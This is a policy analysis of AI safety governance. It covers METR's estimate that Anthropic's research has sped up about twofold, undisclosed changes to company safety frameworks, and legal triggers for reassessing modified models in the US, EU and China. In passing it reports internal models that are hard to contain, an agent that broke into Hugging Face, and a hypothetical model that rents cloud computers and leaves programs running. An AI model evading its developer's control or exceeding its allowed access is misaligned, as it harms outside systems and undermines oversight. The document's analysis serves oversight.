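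In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

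METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, studying staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

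The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

A doubling of overall progress implies a larger change in the research itself, and Cotra's argument for this takes only a line of algebra. Let *c* and *a* be the earlier growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale so that they add. If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, the new rate of algorithmic progress *a*′ must satisfy *c* + *a*′ = 2(*c* + *a*), and so

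*a*′/*a* = 2 + *c*/*a*.

Algorithmic progress must now be 2.5 times as fast if algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, or three times as fast if the two contributed equally. Researchers' work must have sped up by more than this, because they also need computing power for experiments, and that did not speed up with them. Cotra estimates that their work must have sped up perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model reported an average speedup of about twelvefold, but this figure comes from informal polls, which METR had criticised as evidence earlier in the year.

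In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. It also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

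The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter for safety, but it determined whether Anthropic had to declare that it had crossed its own threshold. The interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available measurement could settle whether it had. A company with this kind of threshold needs to say in advance what it will do when the uncertainty range includes the threshold. Treating a plausible crossing as an actual one would have moved the declaration from November to August, though this policy would also produce some false alarms.

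Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which could remove anything from the published assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" (full statement in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable argument for redacting a public report, but it would not apply to a regulator able to keep the evidence confidential.

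METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models. This avoids one of the problems in the Gujarat pollution audits. Anthropic still chose the reviewer, agreed to the timing and decided what the public could read. Even so, within three months the review's answer differed from the one in Anthropic's public report, and the review drew on unreleased models that a review at release would have covered later or not at all.

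### Zhu's study of silent revisions

Companies often revise the documents that contain these triggers. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute examined how much a reader can learn about the revisions from the companies' own explanations. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, including files that companies had replaced without a new version number. Zhu also collected nine related documents and any changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that accompanied a revision.

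Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, recording whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger or threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result.

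Companies had published some explanation for eight of the 12 pairs. For each material change in those eight, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If there are *M* material changes, of which the explanation omits *S* and mentions *P* only vaguely, then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*)/*M* and lenient rate = *S*/*M*.

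The companies' explanations omitted 118 of 392 material changes and identified another 134 only in part, for example by naming a group of commitments without saying how they had changed. The lenient rate, which counts only omitted changes, was 30 per cent (118/392), and the strict rate, which also includes partly identified changes, was 64 per cent (252/392). For changes to triggers and thresholds, the strict rate was similar, at 60 per cent, but the lenient rate was only 18 per cent. Companies usually indicated that a trigger or threshold had changed, but often did not fully explain how.

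Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Google DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, for instance, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

Several of the changes replaced a number or a fixed interval with something looser:

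| Company and revision | Earlier text | Later text | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Full assessment at four times effective compute, or after six months of improvements | Risk report every three to six months | Gave the new interval but not the loss of the fourfold trigger |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI progress accelerates substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | AI progress accelerates substantially from "historical rates" | Described its definitions as "sharpened" |
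| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below one in two on the MASK test | Acceptance criteria without a number | None |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Quarterly evaluation, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Assessment before launch and evaluations after it | Announced that it had replaced the performance criterion |
| Microsoft, version 1 to February 2026 | Discussion of improvements to the framework every six months | Discussion at least every twelve months | Mentioned "adjusting" the interval |

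In their explanations, companies omitted or blurred 70 per cent of weakenings but only 52 per cent of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard the figures were 33 and 30 per cent, so companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the weakenings. Zhu does not infer a motive. The difference could reflect concealment, or the people who write changelogs may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

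The study relies heavily on AI coders. A Claude model did the first round of coding and three repeat rounds, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Zhu adjudicated the disputed cases, but no other human coded anything independently. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study, so an outside check by people would be especially useful. The models agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had announced a change. Their scores on the latter were about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

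The strict figure is more reliable than the lenient one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, while the lenient figure fell from 53 to 30 per cent. The share of weakenings barely changed. The study is reasonable evidence that readers cannot clearly identify most material changes from the companies' explanations, but it would be unwise to rely on its exact figure for the share of changes that the companies left out altogether.

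### When a company can rewrite its own trigger

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a trigger. Anthropic's fourfold rule required an estimate that was hard to make, and a company that could never revise such a rule would keep measuring the wrong thing. New knowledge about a threat can also justify raising or lowering a threshold.

A company is most likely to notice the faults in a trigger when it is about to reach it. Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research in its compliance framework, a companion document written for regulators, on 8 June 2026 and again on 24 July. The second change matched a revision of its main policy. Three weeks later, Anthropic published the report in which it judged that its research had not yet doubled in speed. This sequence does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid reaching it, and its declaration in November is evidence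 against that. But a reader would need every version of the wording to check, and Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance framework from the site that hosted them.

Mowshowitz reads version 3 of Anthropic's policy as a plan of action, because the company can change it at any time, and concludes that its "central principle is trust". The earlier version committed Anthropic to pausing training if a model became too capable for the company's security measures. Version 3.0 replaced this with a commitment to delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length, so anyone who disagreed could object. OpenAI also announced that it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Under both provisions, how a company responds to a trigger depends partly on what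 other companies do.

A revision can also narrow the range of models a framework covers. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework file with a new one under the same version number. The original covered models that would "match or" exceed the abilities of existing frontier models, and the new file left out the words "match or". The framework therefore no longer covered a model that was only as capable as the best existing ones, and readers could not tell from the version number that anything had changed.

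Zhu points out that an auditor who works from the current text takes each of these changes as the new baseline. A reactor operator's revised safety report also becomes the new baseline, but the operator cannot revise section 50.59. An AI company can change the baseline, the test and the consequence of failing it in the same document. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also says that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the rules about internal models are in the policy that the company can change most freely.

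Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The European Union and California already require some explanation of revisions, but a general summary can satisfy them. A redline, a copy marked to show every edit, would provide most of this information. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu found that the redline for the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, marked all five material changes. One of them, a change to the rule for deciding which internal models a risk report must cover, appeared in neither of Anthropic's two written summaries.

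## Which model changes AI laws and bills respond to

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China all have laws that require developers to report, reassess or file again when they make certain changes to an AI model or service. Most of these duties begin when a model reaches the public. Companies cannot rewrite these laws as they can their own safety frameworks, but the American laws let developers decide how large a change must be to trigger these duties, so companies keep much of the control they have over their frameworks.

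### Reports on release in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI legislation, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A "large" developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident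 must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

No official has to read the report before the developer releases the model. The developer can put the required information in a system card, which it would probably have published anyway. California's legislature found that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but not all reported consistently, so the law mostly makes an existing practice compulsory.

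New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its annual audit is the main duty missing from the other two states' laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

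New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same trigger for a transparency report as California's law, in almost the same words. The three laws differ more in their deadlines and periodic duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
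| Report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state agency |
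| Developer's review of its framework | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Enforcer and maximum penalty | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only large developers have periodic duties beyond basic incident reporting and the transparency report. New York and Illinois also require them to file a disclosure statement and renew it on a fixed schedule or after a "material change". The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its models, so "material change" here is not a safety trigger.

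The penalties are small for companies of this size. If delay costs $2 million a month, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine costs the same as about two weeks' delay, even if the company is certain to be caught. The laws probably rely more on embarrassment and the risk of a public lawsuit.

### No statutory definition of "substantially modified"

None of the three statutes defines "substantially modified". Instead, each requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides when it has modified a model enough to require a report. New York requires the framework to explain this "in detail" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*), while California and Illinois require only a description of the company's approach.

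The company therefore writes and publishes its own test for whether a change is material, and is legally bound by it. This is stricter than a voluntary policy, since the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company ignores its test. But a lenient test can still satisfy the law. Suppose the company's framework counts a version as substantially modified only if its average score on a set of general benchmarks rises by ten points. The company could then make a model much better at breaking into computers, leave the average almost unchanged, and release the new version without a report.

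The statutes also don't specify the baseline for the comparison. If a developer compares each version with the one before, small improvements can add up without triggering a report, just as small changes can add up at a reactor. Comparing each version with the one in the last published report would prevent this, but the developer can choose either method.

Smaller developers may have no written test. Everyone who trains a frontier model must report a substantially modified model, but only large developers must write a framework. In Illinois, even large developers will have to report for a year before they must have a framework, because the reporting duty has no separate start date and the framework duty begins in 2028. Most of them will already have a framework for California.

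The case for leaving the term undefined is that nobody yet knows the right definition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" where acting early may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the technical knowledge, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, so that later rules can be better informed. A definition written in 2025 might well have relied on training compute, which has since become a weaker guide.

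Critics reply that the law collects claims without checking them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The objection is especially strong for modified models, because outsiders may not notice a change to a familiar model as readily as the release of a new one.

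If a company loosens its test, the change probably counts as a "material modification" to its framework. The company must then publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state doesn't have to approve the justification, and the company can apply the looser test in the meantime.

### What counts towards the compute threshold

These state laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and later adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A developer therefore can't avoid the laws by stopping pre-training just short of the threshold and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

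It does not address capable models that stay below the threshold, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude releases stayed below it. If Anthropic counted everything the statutes count, SB 53 did not require transparency reports for those models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the law was meant to end reliance on voluntary disclosure.

California planned for the threshold to go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These aims conflict, because a developer can plan its compute in advance but outsiders have to guess the amount. Anyone with access to a model could check a threshold based on test results, but only after the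 model has been trained.

### What Illinois's annual audits can catch

From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the Illinois rules on frameworks and transparency reports. A developer that later qualifies as large has 90 days to begin. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

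The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes material departures from the rules and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

Such an audit could find a modified model that should have had a report under the company's own test, though it might find it months late because the law doesn't require audits more than once a year. It could also show that nobody had applied the test to the changes made since the last audit, which outsiders could not learn from the published reports. But the auditor checks compliance with the statute, and the statute lets the company write the test, so an audit could find full compliance even if the test was so lenient that no important change required a report.

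The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Illinois forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the findings. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to report favorable findings.

California may go further. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state could also order a model to be shut down immediately in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build its own successors. Newsom had recently signed two laws that would help supply the testers, one creating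 a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. The recommendations still need legislation. If California adopts them, review would begin before release, and companies could no longer decide on their own what it must cover.

### The European Union's separate rules for systems and models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines "substantial modification", but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the act's requirements. Under Article 3, a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and the change affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

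A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, then retrains it in an unplanned way that makes it less accurate for older people. The company must assess the software again if the change affects compliance with the accuracy or data requirements. A customer who makes the change takes on the provider's duties. A provider whose system keeps learning can avoid repeated assessments by specifying the expected changes in advance, much as the FDA allows for medical devices.

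For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and national authorities enforce the rules. Where the act requires a certificate from an outside body, the certificate lasts at most four years for listed uses such as biometric identification and five for AI in regulated products, which adds a periodic review. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply mainly from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The proposal did not change the definition of substantial modification.

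General-purpose models, including frontier models, come under a different part of the act. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will, and must then assess and reduce systemic risks. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, everything the original provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so further post-training does not create a new model and the provider's duties continue.

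The Commission needed another rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. Its guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Let *C* be the compute used for the original model and *m* the compute used to modify it. The modifier becomes a provider if

*m* > *C*/3.

For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the training compute of a model with systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

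The criterion is only indicative, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications met it at the time. It is clear for small companies, since someone adapting a model for a law firm will use far less than a third of the model's original compute. But it misses changes that use little compute and have large effects, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. Modifications can also accumulate, since three companies in succession could each add just under a third of the original compute and together almost double it without any of them becoming a provider.

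### The Code of Practice and its conditions for an update

The most detailed European trigger is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable.

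The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The code's examples include material changes to the model's capabilities from further post-training, extra tools or more computing power during use. They also include changes in how people use the model, serious incidents, and new evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate. If the signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update and the underlying risk assessment before putting the change on the market.

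This is the best-designed trigger among the laws and codes compared here. It measures changes against the justification in the last report, so small changes add up until together they undermine it. The trigger also works when the model is unchanged but somebody has found a new way round its safeguards. The company still decides whether its justification has been undermined, but it has already given the AI Office that justification in writing, so the office can compare the decision with it.

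The code also requires signatories to provide updated reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Signatories must also review their whole safety framework at least once a year. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with billions in revenue, that maximum is much larger than $1 million.

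### China's triggers for new functions and more users

China's rules apply more to the service offered to the public than to the model behind it. Regulations from 2018 cover online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise large numbers of people. The operator must carry out a security assessment, itself or through an outside body, before launching such a service or adding a function with such capabilities. Rules from 2023 apply the same duty to generative AI services with the same capabilities.

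It must do so again if new technology or user growth greatly changes how the service works and what influence it can have. A third trigger is the spread of illegal or harmful content that existing controls have failed to stop. The operator must submit its report before launching a new service or function, and within 30 working days if the trigger is user growth or harmful content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces these rules with the police.

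Operators must also file information about their algorithms with the regulator and update it within ten working days of any change. They also have to check their algorithms, models and data regularly, but the rules set no interval.

None of the three American state laws has a trigger based on user numbers, although a model can do more harm when more people use it. A draft that the Chinese regulator published in December 2025 for human-like AI companions would require an assessment when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. "Significant" growth is vague, but an operator knows how many users it has, and an inspector can check the number.

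The Chinese assessments concentrate on controlling content, verifying users and keeping records, so they would be a poor test of whether a model could help make a weapon or evade its developer's control. The trigger might still be useful elsewhere with a different assessment.

### More training, new tools and internal use

The differences between these laws are clearer when they are applied to the same three changes. A developer might give a released model much more post-training, connect an unchanged model to new tools, or use a new model only inside the company.

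| Law or code | Released model given much more post-training | Unchanged model given new tools | New model kept for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Report by release, if the developer's test counts the change as substantial | Report only if the developer treats new tools as modifying the model | No release report; regular summaries of any internal-use risk assessments |
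| EU Code of Practice | Update before the change goes on the market, if it materially undermines the last report | The same test, which mentions tools explicitly | Act requires notice at the compute threshold; other duties may not apply |
| Chinese rules on public services | New assessment if the service's functions and public influence change greatly | New assessment before launch, if the function can influence or mobilise the public | None under the generative AI rules, if the company offers no service to the public |

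Post-training is the easiest case for the American laws. It produces a new version, which the developer will probably want to advertise as an improvement. A company that announces a large gain in coding ability will struggle to argue that it made no "substantial modification", unless its framework defines that term oddly.

It is harder to tell how the state laws apply to new tools. The laws refer to a modified version of a frontier model, and they define a model's weights but not the software around it. A company that lets an old model send emails and run programs for days at a time can argue that it has changed the product and not the model. The Code of Practice avoids this argument by listing tools among the changes that may require an update. Whether new tools count is even simpler to settle for high-risk systems in the EU, because the law regulates the whole system.

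The largest gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. In all three states, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a new model throughout its own business without publishing a transparency report. A large developer must describe in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and it must follow that framework. It must also send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but it decides how thorough those assessments are.

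The EU's position is less clear. A developer may have to notify the Commission about a model before release if the model has reached the compute threshold, but most other duties depend on placing the model on the market. A recital in the AI Act exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its public products might not qualify for this exemption, though it could argue that it does.

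Incident reports do not fully fill the gap either. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was built on OpenAI models, including one that OpenAI had not released. The breach does not appear to have met any of California's definitions of a critical safety incident that require injury, death or enormous damage. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

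The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill written in response to that breach, has a similar problem. Read literally, it might not have covered the breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

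### Why a trigger tied to release matters

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

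If a company kept the models its staff considered most dangerous internal, a law that applies only on release would require the least scrutiny of those models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An internal model can still attack outside computers, as an OpenAI model did, or speed up work on a more dangerous successor.

Release is still a reasonable trigger for some risks. A public model may have hundreds of millions of users, some of whom want to misuse it, and a company cannot take back weights it has published. Outsiders can also see a release and ask where the report is. They usually cannot see when a company starts using a model internally, so someone inside the company has to check whether a trigger based on internal use has been met.

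Rules on release can also make internal use more attractive, depending on how burdensome they are. The state reports cost so little that they are unlikely to influence a company's plans, but having to wait months for a licence to release a model might persuade a company to keep using it internally and delay applying.

### Approval, tests and vetoes in the federal proposals

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in when the review takes place and whether the developer must wait for a decision.

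Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Because approval is tied to release, a company could avoid the bill's heaviest burden by keeping a model internal.

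Senator Schiff argues that AI companies cannot be left to police themselves, citing the profit motive and a "collective action problem" among competitors (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). Schiff had also called for independent monitors inside AI companies in a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

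The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Of the three bills, this one deals most directly with the internal-use gap, and the embedded evaluators could notice a model that the company had not announced.

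The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources it puts into developing them. Such a limit could catch a long series of small improvements that were each too minor to trigger a review. A limit on capability gains would be hard to enforce because capabilities have no agreed scale. Inputs such as compute would be easier to measure, but a company could stay within a limit on them and still improve its models with better algorithms.

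Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies most on reports and outside audits, and would set no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July would have required developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The government could step in if a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A developer would not normally need permission to proceed, although the government could stop it.

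This approach is attractive because it might pass. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. The July version would also have prevented states from adding their own duties in these areas, which would have frozen or displaced the state triggers. Trahan's November outline would instead set a federal minimum and keep state laws that are more protective.

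Anthropic's proposal, in Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November, would start the review earliest. It would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees. The government could block a model it judged unsafe but, as described, would not have to license every model. Before training, there is no model to test, so evaluators would have to rely on its planned size, data and methods. They could judge whether the company's security is adequate, but could tell much less about what the model will be able to do.

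Some critics think none of this is enough. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI, replied to Amodei that the law must forbid AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a ban or pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation in favour of voluntary commitments, and wrote in September that strong rules would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

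If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. At the 2025 pace, a company would release about five more major models before the new tests began.

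## Applying a reactor-style change test to AI development

American state laws let AI developers write their own tests for a "substantially modified" model. Section 50.59, the reactor rule, is a ready-made alternative, because its eight criteria separate changes that need approval from those that do not. Trying them on a single change is the easiest way to judge whether they would work for AI.

### A coding model that starts to work alone for days

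A hypothetical developer sells a model that writes software. The model's last risk assessment assumed sessions of up to an hour with about 50 actions, such as editing a file or running a command. The customer approves each command, and the model works in a sealed environment without internet access. The assessment covers three harmful events: a user gets help with a cyberattack, the model damages the customer's files, or someone steals the model's weights. A classifier screens requests for signs of an attack.

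The developer now gives the model several more weeks of reinforcement learning on long projects. The new version can work for three days at a time and take about 5,000 actions. It has a web browser, an email account and a password for renting cloud computers. Nobody approves its commands any more, though a monitoring program reads its log.

At a reactor, a change like this would go straight to full evaluation. Section 50.59 covers procedures that include "assumed operator actions and response times", according to the eCFR, and the customer's approval was an action of that kind. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems with bodies, lists changes that can undo an earlier safety claim, including four that this developer has made: fine-tuning, new tools, new tasks and new rules about what the system may do on its own.

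Reactor engineers evaluate changes separately unless the changes depend on one another. These changes do, because the developer trained the model to use the tools, so one evaluation should cover them all.

### The eight questions

| Subject of the reactor criterion | Question for the AI developer | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Accident frequency | Does the change make a harmful event in the last assessment more than minimally more frequent? | Probably, but nobody knows by how much |
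| Likelihood of a malfunction | Does it make a safeguard more than minimally more likely to fail? | Testable for the classifier, harder for the monitor |
| Consequences of an accident | Does it more than minimally worsen the harm from an event in the last assessment? | Probably, but there is no agreed unit of harm |
| Consequences of a malfunction | Does it more than minimally worsen the harm if a safeguard fails? | Probably, because no person checks each command |
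| New type of accident | Could it cause a credible harmful event of a type missing from the last assessment? | Yes |
| New result of a malfunction | Could a safeguard fail with a result missing from the last assessment? | Yes |
| Limits on barriers | Does it exceed or alter a limit on something that contains the model? | Yes, for network access |
| Method of evaluation | Does the new assessment depart from the earlier method? | Yes, because the old tests are too short |

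At a reactor, a single "yes" requires prior approval, so under the same rule this developer would have to stop and apply for it. Judging from the table, some of the questions suit AI much better than others.

### Questions the developer can answer

The test's clearest result is that the change makes a new type of accident possible. With a cloud account, the model could rent a computer, copy a program onto it and leave it running after the customer's project ends. The old assessment covers nothing similar because the model had no network connection then. After the Hugging Face breach, such an event is also credible enough to count. The developer can reach this result by comparing the event with those in the old assessment, and needs only a rough sense of what is likely.

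A vague assessment would weaken the test. If the old assessment had listed "cyber harm" in general, the developer could argue that it already covered the abandoned program. The test also depends on someone thinking of the accident, as with the gas-producing salt in the research reactor.

A change can also give a safeguard's failure a new result. Before, when the classifier missed a harmful request, the model proposed a harmful command and the customer could still refuse to run it. Now the model may take thousands of further actions before anyone looks. The developer can determine whether the result is new without knowing why the classifier misses harmful requests.

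For barriers, the developer needs written limits. "No outside connections" is as definite a limit as a containment's design pressure, and the browser plainly alters it. Other barriers have no such limit. Few people could say, for example, how many employees may have access to a model's weights before the barrier against theft has changed.

The question about methods may be the most useful for AI. The NRC's inspection manual separates a method from its inputs. Flow rates and dimensions are inputs, while mathematical models, assumptions and statistical treatment are part of the method. For an AI model, the new weights are an input. The instructions testers give the model, the time they allow, the number of attempts and the scoring rule are part of the method.

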